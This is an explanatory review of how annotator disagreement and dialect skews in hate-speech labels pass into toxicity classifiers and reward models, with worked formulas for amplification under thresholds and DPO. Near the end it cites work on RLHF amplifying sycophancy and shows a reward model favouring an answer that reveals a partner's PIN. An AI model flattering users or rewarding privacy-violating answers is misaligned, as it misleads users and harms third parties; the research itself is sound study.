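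Panels with an even number of members need a rule for ties, and that rule alone can skew the result. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, describe AfriHate, a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages. In five of the languages, some posts had four labels, and a two–two tie that included "hate" counted as hate. A panel of four drawn from a pool split evenly between groups A and B would flag the phrase 61% of the time if ties counted as toxic and 24% of the time if they counted as harmless.

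### Whose judgements the vote resembles

In the pool that is 75% A, another member of group A would agree with the three-person majority 61% of the time, and another member of group B only 35%. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for such differences in real datasets on hate speech, sentiment and six emotions by calculating Cohen's kappa between each person's labels and the majority labels for the same texts.

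The majority vote represented some labellers poorly. Their agreement with it, measured by kappa, was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 labellers on "disgust" and similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 on sentiment. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that some of these labellers may have been careless. The emotion labels are also rare, so disagreeing with the majority on a few items can lower a labeller's kappa sharply.

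The evidence about social groups is more limited. Prabhakaran and colleagues could compare them only in the sentiment dataset, where average kappa was 0.42 for white labellers and 0.37 for Black labellers (p = 0.03). This gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The test also seems to have used about 2,390 observations, more than the number of labellers, so it may have counted some people more than once, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

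A majority vote can also override the people who know most about a text. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a 2019 study of gang-related tweets, in which people from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Such people are rare on crowdsourcing platforms, so they would usually be outvoted.

### Keeping the disagreement

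Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between labellers carries information that datasets and models should keep. The simplest way to keep it is to train on soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each answer. If two of three people flag a text, the model's target is 0.67 instead of 1. The usual training objective for one text is to minimise

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where q is the share who flagged the text and p is the model's predicted probability. The minimum is at p = q, so a well-trained model would give the phrase a score of about 62.5% in the pool that is 75% A, where majority labels would produce 68%. Soft labels remove the exaggeration that voting adds, but the imbalance in the pool remains. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which learning the label shares as an additional task improved accuracy, even in identifying parts of speech.

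*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the share of people who object doesn't show who they are. To show that, a model has to learn from each person's labels separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave BERT a separate output for each labeller but shared the rest of the network, then took a majority vote over the predictions. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech. Its F1 was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. It caught 60% of the hateful posts, down from 69%, but 59% of the posts it flagged were hateful, up from 50%.

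In a dataset with 82 labellers, the separate outputs did better on two of six emotions and worse on four, though the differences were mostly within the variation between training runs. Some labellers had supplied too few examples for the model to learn from. The separate outputs were more clearly useful for predicting where people would disagree. On the Gab posts, the spread of the model's predictions tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, so a platform could use that spread to send contested posts to human moderators. The extra outputs added about two minutes to a 20-minute training run.

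Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets the user of a classifier choose whose judgement counts. It predicts how each annotator in the training data would rate a new comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups, and the system repeatedly draws matching jurors and combines their predicted ratings. In the two-group example, a jury of six from each group would bring the estimated flag rate back to 45%, even though group A makes up 75% of the annotator pool, provided the model predicted both groups' ratings accurately.

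The jury system's predictions of individual toxicity ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as juries that mirrored the dataset's labellers would have had. They changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jury matters in practice, but there is no neutral set of answers for testing whether the changes were improvements.

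Later systems differ mainly in how they combine information about individuals and groups. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, added a learned numerical profile of each labeller and improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 labellers. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a network that sends each judgement to specialised subnetworks chosen by the text, the labeller and the labeller's demographic details. On a set of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, it had the lowest error for every demographic group, and jury learning did much worse. No system did best on all five datasets, and a version of Llama did best on one about chatbot safety. In four of the five, at least 85% of the labellers in the test data also appeared in the training data,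 so some of the network's advantage may come from recognising individuals, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments.

Belay and colleagues grouped labellers who tended to agree with each other and gave each group its own output, which needs no demographic information. They compared this with training on majority labels for sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories:

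| Task | Majority labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

These averages overstate the usual benefit. The median gain across the hate speech datasets was 6.4 points, but the score for isiZulu rose from 21.0 to 89.7, which accounts for about two fifths of the average gain. For sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, the model trained on majority labels scored 26.5, which is what a classifier would get by labelling every text neutral. Some of the models apparently failed to train, so their low scores are poor evidence against voting.

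Belay and colleagues measured success by how well a model reproduced the majority labels, as did Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues in the F1 comparison on Gab. Fleisig and colleagues consider this a general weakness of perspectivist research, because it judges new methods by the standard they are meant to replace. In earlier work that Gordon and colleagues cite, a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 (guessing scores 0.5) once the test accounted for people outside the majority. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) proposes instead calculating F1 for each labeller and averaging the results, so that the most prolific labellers do not dominate.

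Even if a classifier preserves every annotator's opinion, a platform must still decide whether to remove a post. Keeping the labels separate lets the platform choose a jury of annotators or a threshold after training. It can make that choice openly and change it without collecting new data. Developers face the same choice when they tune chatbots on conflicting preference labels.

### Carelessness or conviction

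The main objection to keeping every label is that some disagreement is error, and a model trained on all the labels will learn from the mistakes too. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) therefore recommends fixing the causes of noise, such as unclear guidelines, while still recording label variation. But Deng and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to tell whether a particular label is a mistake or an opinion.

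Perspectivists reply that a project can check people's attention without checking their opinions. CommitmentBank's creators, who built a dataset of inferences from short texts, included control items with clear answers and discarded the data of people who got them wrong. Fleisig and colleagues recommend such items, and also mention checking how long people take and whether they answer similar questions consistently. These checks can catch someone who clicks at random without excluding an attentive person who has an unusual view of a contested post.

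Evidence also suggests that much disagreement is not random. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues cite, more than a third of labellers on average disagreed with a "toxic" verdict, even after researchers had allowed for noise. Chen and colleagues shuffled the labellers' identities within each item 5,000 times and found that labellers differed in how they explained their labels much more than chance would produce. But a consistent habit may not reflect a considered opinion, since someone who misunderstood the guideline on the first day may repeat the same mistake for weeks.

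In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to separate labellers' mistakes from sincere disagreement statistically. Older methods such as MACE assume that each item has one correct label and rate labellers' reliability on that basis, so members of a dissenting minority can look incompetent. NUTMEG allows each group its own correct label. It assumes that a labeller either gives the group's answer or responds without regard to it, and estimates how often each person does each.

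Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 labellers, a fifth of them in the minority, and five labels for each of 500 items. NUTMEG's reliability estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It also recovered most of the minority's labels, though less accurately than the majority's, because few minority members had judged each item.

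The simulation suited the method because all members of a group held the same opinion. Wang and colleagues found that real demographic groups are much less uniform. If NUTMEG used such groups, it would treat much sincere individual disagreement as error. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping labellers by their labelling behaviour instead. These groups might fit people's opinions better, but labellers who had misread the guideline in the same way could then form their own group.

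## Dialect and toxicity: a skew followed from label to classifier

If nearly all labellers misread a text in the same way, neither a majority vote nor a separate output for each labeller will reveal the mistake. Labellers may often misread African American English (AAE) in this way. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday", and many Black speakers use the form of the n-word ending in "-a" as a friendly term. Labellers who don't know this may take both as insults.

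In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced this problem from the labels to the classifiers trained on them. They used the 2017 dataset of about 25,000 tweets from the first section ("the Davidson dataset") and a 2018 dataset of almost 100,000 tweets collected by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others ("the Founta dataset"). For the Founta dataset, five crowd workers marked each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or none of these.

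Neither dataset records the tweet writers' race or dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and others built from 60 million tweets. That model combines those tweets' locations with census data to learn which words are typical of areas with particular racial make-ups. It estimates the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in white-aligned English, the variety it associates with white areas.

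In the Davidson dataset, the probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the Founta dataset, it correlated with "abusive" at 0.35. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively.

### What the classifiers learned

Sap and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset and compared its mistakes in the two dialects. The table shows the false positive rate for each label, which is the share of tweets without that label that the classifier wrongly marked as having it.

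| Training data | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The classifiers also made the opposite mistake more often with white-aligned tweets. Among tweets that labellers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the Founta classifier classed 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as normal, compared with 4.2% of those in AAE.

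Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The Davidson classifier labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, because labellers had marked nearly all the AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier usually gave them the same label. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, divided the dataset in the same way and found that labellers had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set as offensive or hateful, leaving only 49 on which a classifier could produce a false alarm. A false-alarm rate of 46.3% measured on about 49 tweets could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction, but it would still be far above 9.0%. The Founta figure is more reliable because about 29% of the AAE tweets in that test set were non-toxic.

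Xia and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because the test labels share any skew in the training labels.

### Tweets that nobody had labelled

To test whether the classifiers would treat other tweets in the same way, Sap and colleagues then applied them to 56 million tweets with estimated dialects, and to 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The table shows the average probability that each classifier gave to its main toxic label.

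| Classifier and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Black authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The probabilities were about twice as high for AAE as for white-aligned English, and about 1.5 times as high for Black authors as for white ones. The second comparison is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on the dialect model. Its smaller gap is unsurprising, since many Black people use AAE in only some of their tweets, or in none.

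However, nobody had judged whether these tweets were toxic. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about swearing and abuse. Without this assumption, the higher probabilities could partly reflect a real difference in toxicity.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a similar test with five datasets: the two above, two on racism and sexism (one by Waseem and Hovy, one by Waseem alone), and Golbeck and others' dataset on harassment. They trained a logistic regression on each dataset and applied it to tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black or white areas.

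| Training data | Who labelled it | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Crowd workers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

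The only label that any classifier assigned significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy data, and only 0.3% of those tweets received it. Most examples of racism in that dataset were anti-Muslim, so the classifier had little anti-Black language to learn from.

The pattern appeared whether the labellers were academics, activists or crowd workers. They may all have shared a skew, but all five teams had also used keywords to find at least some of their tweets, which could produce the same pattern even if the labellers made no mistakes.

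### Telling labellers the dialect

To test directly how labellers contribute to the skew, Sap and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, chosen to cover different dialects and labels. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw a note giving the tweet's dialect, as estimated by an AI system, and a third saw a note about the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Researchers call this use of notes priming. Each worker was in only one group, and each tweet received five ratings per group.

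Workers said whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. These are the results for AAE tweets:

| What workers saw | Mean, "to you" | Mean, "to anyone" | Share of "yes", "to anyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 0.30 | 0.44 | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 0.25 | 0.44 | 30.1% |

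Both kinds of priming significantly lowered the ratings for "anyone", by about a fifth. Only race priming significantly lowered the ratings for "you".

The tweets were the same in every group, so how the researchers found them can't explain the difference. But besides adding the notes, the researchers told both primed groups in the instructions that AAE speakers consider the n-word and the suffix "-ass" harmless. One worked example in the race version was a tweet by a Black author that used the n-word and was marked "No" for toxicity. Priming therefore gave workers a rule, much as a prescriptive guideline would, as well as information about the author. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from each.

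Sap and colleagues note that workers may also have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and no group of AAE speakers rated the same tweets for comparison. Lower ratings are more accurate for friendly tweets but less accurate for abusive ones. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls priming "a tricky task".

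The statistical evidence is probably weaker than the reported significance suggests. The unprimed group had 110 workers, the dialect group 143 and the race group 81, so each worker must have given dozens of ratings on average. A simple t-test doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others, the problem that Maurer and colleagues found in the POPQUORN analysis. Labellers' attitudes may also have differed between the groups, which could matter because the later survey by Sap and colleagues linked conservative politics and racist beliefs to harsher ratings of AAE.

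### Retraining on changed labels

Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the ratings people gave after priming, and no later study appears to have trained one on such ratings. It is therefore unknown how much priming would reduce a classifier's false alarms.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest substitute, an experiment in which labels were changed automatically. The researchers merged the Founta dataset's "abusive" and "hateful" labels into one toxic category and dropped spam. They then had GPT-3 rewrite each AAE tweet in white-aligned English, using four examples by the linguist Arthur Spears. If labellers had marked the original as toxic but a classifier labelled the rewritten version non-toxic, the researchers changed the original's label to non-toxic. For instance, they relabelled a tweet saying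 that someone "needs anger management" after GPT-3 replaced the n-word with "guy".

This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%. The first three authors checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average. Zhou and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the original labels and on the changed ones.

| Measure | Original labels | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate for AAE tweets | 16.8% | 12.7% |
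| Tweets by Black authors flagged | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| Tweets by white authors flagged | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| F1 on the original test labels | 92.3 | 91.6 |

The texts and the pretrained model were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the labels. Changing about 3% of the toxic labels narrowed the gap between Black and white authors by roughly a third, from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7. Some reduction was likely, because the procedure could only turn toxic labels into non-toxic ones. But the flag rate fell by about 16% for Black authors and 4% for white authors, so the gap did not narrow simply because the classifier flagged everyone less often.

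The experiment doesn't show that better-informed people would make the same changes. GPT-3 often removed swear words as well as dialect, and the classifier used on the rewritten tweets was trained on the skewed labels or on the rewritten tweets with those labels. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as labellers instead.

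### Sampling or labelling

Keyword searches used to collect data can link AAE with toxicity even if every label is correct, but later papers often treat labeller bias as the settled explanation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for example, describes models that "propagate the bias" in the datasets and adds that the bias reflects who does the labelling.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 tweets in each dialect are offensive. A keyword search finds 300 of the offensive ones in each dialect. It also finds 20 harmless AAE tweets and 300 harmless white-aligned ones, because some keywords have innocent meanings that are more common in white-aligned English. Perfect labellers would then mark 94% of the AAE tweets in the sample as offensive, but only 50% of the white-aligned ones. A classifier trained on this sample could learn to treat AAE words as a sign of offence.

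The numbers are invented, but something similar may have happened in the Davidson dataset. The Hatebase list used to collect it includes "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", which are usually harmless. According to Davidson and colleagues, AAE is also over-represented because some listed words that are common in AAE appear on Twitter more often than other listed words. The Founta dataset began with a random sample, but its creators added tweets that contained Hatebase terms and had negative sentiment. Labellers marked 71% of the AAE tweets in its test set as toxic, compared with 32% of the whole dataset.

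The dialect model also complicates this because it relies on individual words. If a swear word is more common in mostly Black areas, it raises a tweet's estimated probability of being AAE and also makes an "offensive" label more likely. Part of the correlation between AAE and "offensive" could then come from the same words raising both.

Sap and colleagues checked whether any single word was responsible for the correlations by removing the tweets that contained it and recalculating. Almost all of the correlations held up. The exception was the link between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word, while the link with "abusive" rose slightly to 0.38. Removing one word at a time doesn't test the combined effect of many swear words.

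Sampling can't explain why different instructions produced different ratings of the same tweets, so labelling must still be part of the explanation, unless the workers in the priming experiment changed their ratings only to please the researchers. But the published results don't show how much labelling and sampling each contribute. Sap and colleagues report the effect of priming on AAE tweets only, so it isn't clear how much of the gap with white-aligned tweets priming would close. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a random sample of tweets in both dialects, with reliable toxicity labels from people who understand AAE.

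### Swearing, reclaimed slurs and grammar

In the Founta data, Zhou and colleagues found that toxic labels correlate more strongly with swear words (0.67) than with African American English (0.41). RoBERTa flagged as toxic 65% of the tweets that contained a swear word but that labellers had considered harmless.

To see how far particular words explained the racial gap, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson classifier was less likely to call black-aligned tweets hate speech (58%, against 65%) but more likely to call them offensive (42%, against 35%). It gave one label or the other to over 99% of both groups, so the dialect of the rest of the tweet hardly affected whether the classifier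 flagged a tweet with this word.

The Founta classifier still showed a gap among tweets with "bitch", calling 7.4% of the black-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones hate speech, though it labelled nearly all the others "abusive". The two words are also too rare to explain most of the original difference. The Davidson classifier flagged about 22% of all black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive, a gap of 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the difference in how often the words appear in the two groups would account for only about 3 of those points.

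Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of swearing more broadly. They trained BERT on each of the two datasets and applied both models to about 6,000 AAE tweets containing swear words, before and after replacing those words with milder ones.

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | After replacing swear words |
|---|---|---|
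| Davidson, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The milder tweets were still much more likely to be flagged than AAE tweets in general, 28.5% of which the Davidson classifier marked as offensive. Some replacements were incomplete or awkward, but 78% of the 50 tweets checked had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and found an effect in the same direction, but its size depended heavily on which replacements they chose.

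Harris and colleagues also looked for AAE grammar, such as "finna" for something about to happen and "he be" for a habit. The classifiers flagged tweets with these features about as often as other AAE tweets. For example, the Davidson classifier labelled 28.3% of tweets with AAE auxiliary verbs offensive. But every tweet in the comparison was likely to be in AAE, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers treat AAE grammar like white-aligned grammar.

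*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube comments, tweets and transcripts of spoken interviews. Most of the tools still showed a bias related to AAE expressions after the analysis controlled for parts of speech, types of word and meaning. Swearing therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the effect.

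Even the part that swearing explains may reflect a skew in the labels, because labellers have to decide whether a swear word is offensive in a given tweet. Waseem and others argued in 2018 that labellers should never mark the n-word ending in "-a" as offensive, since AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues accept that a system shouldn't penalise Black people for using it, but object that the rule leaves open what to do when a white user directs it at a Black user. A labeller who sees only the text of a tweet often can't tell these cases apart.

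### Removing dialect during training

Relabelling is expensive, so researchers have also tried to stop classifiers from using dialect as a clue. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training. One part of their network learned to predict toxicity, while a second part, the adversary, learned to predict the dialect from the network's internal representation of the tweet. They then trained the network to keep predicting toxicity while reducing the adversary's accuracy to chance.

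With the Founta data, the false positive rate for abusive language in AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. On a separate sample of AAE tweets, which Xia and colleagues assumed to be harmless, the rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. With the Davidson data, the false positive rate for offensive language in AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute this rise to the test group having only 49 tweets, but the rate on the separate sample also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%. When labellers have marked 97% of the AAE tweets as toxic, a network has few examples of harmless AAE to learn from. The adversary could also still detect dialect to some extent, and pushing the training further made the toxicity predictions much worse.

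Zhou and colleagues tried other methods on the Founta data. One trained RoBERTa alongside a simple model given only the dialect probabilities, so that training would reward RoBERTa less for using the same clue. Another kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa to learn. The second method cut the false positive rate for AAE from 16.8% to 13.7%, nearly as much as relabelling did, but the gap between Black and white authors stayed at 5.3 points. A lower false positive rate on AAE test tweets therefore doesn't guarantee fairer treatment of Black authors.

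*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) instead added a specialised classifier trained on AAE. Such a classifier still needs accurate labels for AAE, which are scarce. Dialect may also interact with other characteristics. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022) found that models were biased against tweets in AAE and against tweets that its tools identified as masculine. It also found that balancing the training data by gender made the models fairer.

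### The same dialect in reward models

Similar differences appear in the reward models that developers use to tune chatbots. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They used grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 questions and their answers from RewardBench, a standard test, into AAE. Each question has a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is correct if it gives the better one a higher score.

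All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE version, by an average of 4 percentage points, or about 74 more wrong choices. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared the models' scores for the same answer in each dialect. All 17 models scored the original wording higher on average than the machine-translated AAE, with moderate to large effect sizes (Cohen's d from 0.44 to 1.03). Even when the question was in AAE, every model gave higher average scores to answers in white-aligned English. Training a chatbot on these scores would make it less likely to reply in AAE to users who write in it.

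Results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both the AAE and the white-aligned versions. Six models scored white-aligned English significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts came mostly from social media and had no questions attached, unlike the material reward models normally train on. But the machine translations were also unusual. In earlier tests of the spelling rules, AAE speakers rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The models' scores may therefore partly reflect unnatural text. Translating the same questions and answers into another dialect, or adding random misspellings, would help to test this.

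Even a clear preference for white-aligned English would not show that labellers caused it. Mire and colleagues found very little AAE in the public preference datasets behind the models, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. The models may also have acquired the preference in pretraining. Most preference datasets include little information about who the labellers were, and the researchers did not retrain any model with different labels. The accuracy test also assumes that the better answer is still better after translation, which they checked on only a limited number of examples.

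## How training copies or enlarges a skew

Training a model on skewed labels can copy the skew, enlarge it or shrink it. Researchers call it amplification when the skew is larger in the model's output than in the labels it learned from. Amplification can happen when a classifier turns probabilities into decisions, when a model relies on a crude clue, and when developers tune a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model.

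### From a split vote to one verdict

Suppose 60% of a labeller pool would flag a certain phrase as toxic. A classifier trained on their individual labels, or on soft labels, gives the phrase about a 60% probability of being toxic. But a filter must either flag a text or not, and most filters use the likelier label. Such a filter would flag every text whose label depends on the phrase, so a 60/40 split among labellers becomes a 100/0 split in the output.

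Applying a threshold can enlarge a gap between groups. Suppose a filter flags any text that labellers would flag more than 50% of the time. If labellers flag a greeting 45% of the time in one dialect and 55% in another, the filter always flags the second version and never the first, so a 10-point gap in the labels becomes a 100-point gap in the decisions. If the rates are 30% and 45%, the filter flags neither version and the gap disappears. A threshold therefore enlarges the gap when the two rates fall on opposite sides of it and removes the gap when they fall on the same side. Raising the threshold to 80% would stop the filter from flagging either version of the greeting, but it would enlarge gaps between texts with rates just below and just above 80%.

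A model that picked its answer at random according to the learned probabilities would flag the phrase 60% of the time. Chatbots normally do roughly this, drawing each word in proportion to its probability, so they are less prone to this form of amplification. Developers can make them more prone to it by lowering a setting called "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely.

### Shortcuts

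Shortcut learning means relying on an easy clue that predicts the labels in the training data instead of the reasoning the task requires. For example, if labellers often contradict a caption by writing a sentence with "nobody" in it, a model can learn to treat that word as a sign of contradiction. Training adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors, and relying on a single word often reduces them faster than using context. Once the model can predict most labels from that word, few errors remain from which it could learn the harder distinction.

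A model that relies on a shortcut can amplify a skew even when the labels are accurate. Suppose labellers read 1,000 tweets containing the same swear word and correctly mark 700 as toxic. A model that used context as well as they did would flag the same 700, but one that detected only the word could do no better than give every tweet a 70% probability of being toxic. With a threshold of 50%, it would flag all 1,000, including the 300 harmless ones. The less a model can distinguish between examples within a category, the more its predictions depend on the category's average. This would fit Parmar and colleagues' finding that larger models usually lost less accuracy on questions without the guideline's pattern.

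*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Jieyu Zhao and others, introduced an early measure of amplification, using labelled images. For each activity, the researchers compared the share of one gender among the people doing it in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions:

amplification = share in predictions − share in training labels

Amplification was measured for whichever gender the training labels already favoured in each activity, then averaged over the activities. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions, so the amplification for cooking was 17 percentage points. A model would produce this result if it labelled about half of the men correctly and the rest as women, because "woman" is more often the correct label for someone cooking.

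The measure assumes that the new images contain the same mix of people as the training images. It also doesn't identify the source of the original imbalance. Most of the cooks in these photographs really were women, so the skew came from the choice of images, not from the labellers.

### Tuning against a reward model

Chatbots go through a further stage in which a skew can grow. If labellers prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability p, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the reward model's two scores differ by

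r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

If labellers choose answers in a certain style 55% of the time when everything else is equal, a well-fitted reward model scores that style 0.20 points higher (ln(0.55 / 0.45)). At this stage, the skew is the same size as in the labels.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have departed from the old ones, so β is the strength of the pull towards the original model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

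new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this result to train a chatbot on preference labels without building a separate reward model, a method known as DPO. For two styles that differ only in the labellers' preference, the result becomes

new odds = original odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.20 gives an exponent of 2.0, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A style found in half of the original model's answers would appear in 7.4 / 8.4, or about 88%, of the trained model's answers. A style that began in 10% of answers would rise to about 45%. The table shows the results for other values, starting from 50%.

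| Labellers prefer the style | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 51% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% of the time | 53% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% of the time | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1, the chatbot uses the style exactly as often as labellers choose it. Lowering β enlarges the preference, and raising β shrinks it.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the preference exactly, that training reaches the best possible solution, and that answers in the two styles have the same average quality and vary equally in quality. Values of β are hard to compare between projects because doubling all the reward scores has the same effect as halving β.

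The calculation also assumes that the original model is equally likely to use the style on every question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the shift on a question is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the original share of answers with the trait. This product is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model nearly always or nearly never shows the trait. Suppose the original model uses bullet points in 99% of its answers to half of the questions and in 1% of its answers to the other half. Its overall rate is still 50%, but the tuning that produced 88% in the earlier case would raise it only to about 53%.

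Some developers leave the chatbot unchanged, have it write several answers, and use the reward model to pick the best one. If the answers were otherwise equal, even a slight preference for a style would decide the choice. If each of four answers independently had a 50% chance of having the style, the chosen answer would have it 94% of the time. Differences in quality between real answers weaken this effect.

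### Names, length and formatting

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured amplification in chatbots by introducing a skew of known size. They signed every answer in a preference dataset with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated labellers then chose between the answers. On average, they favoured answers signed with women's names by about one point on the reward scale, which means choosing them 73% of the time when the answers are equally good.

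Preference training with DPO raised the share of signatures using women's names from 50% to 96% in one of the two main models and from 47% to 97% in the other. The researchers had also planted a preference for names associated with Black people, but gave a third of the labellers the opposite preference. The opposing votes partly cancelled out, so these names won only about 67% of the comparisons in which nothing else differed. Their share of the models' signatures still rose from 52% to 99%.

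The models had started near an even balance, so the change must have come from the preference labels. When Ferrara and colleagues added a term to the training objective to absorb the labellers' preference for certain names, 81% to 95% of the shift disappeared. However, a skew in signatures is unusually easy to enlarge, because a model can change the signature without altering the rest of the answer.

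The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real labellers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the labellers preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the larger model's from 310 to 378.

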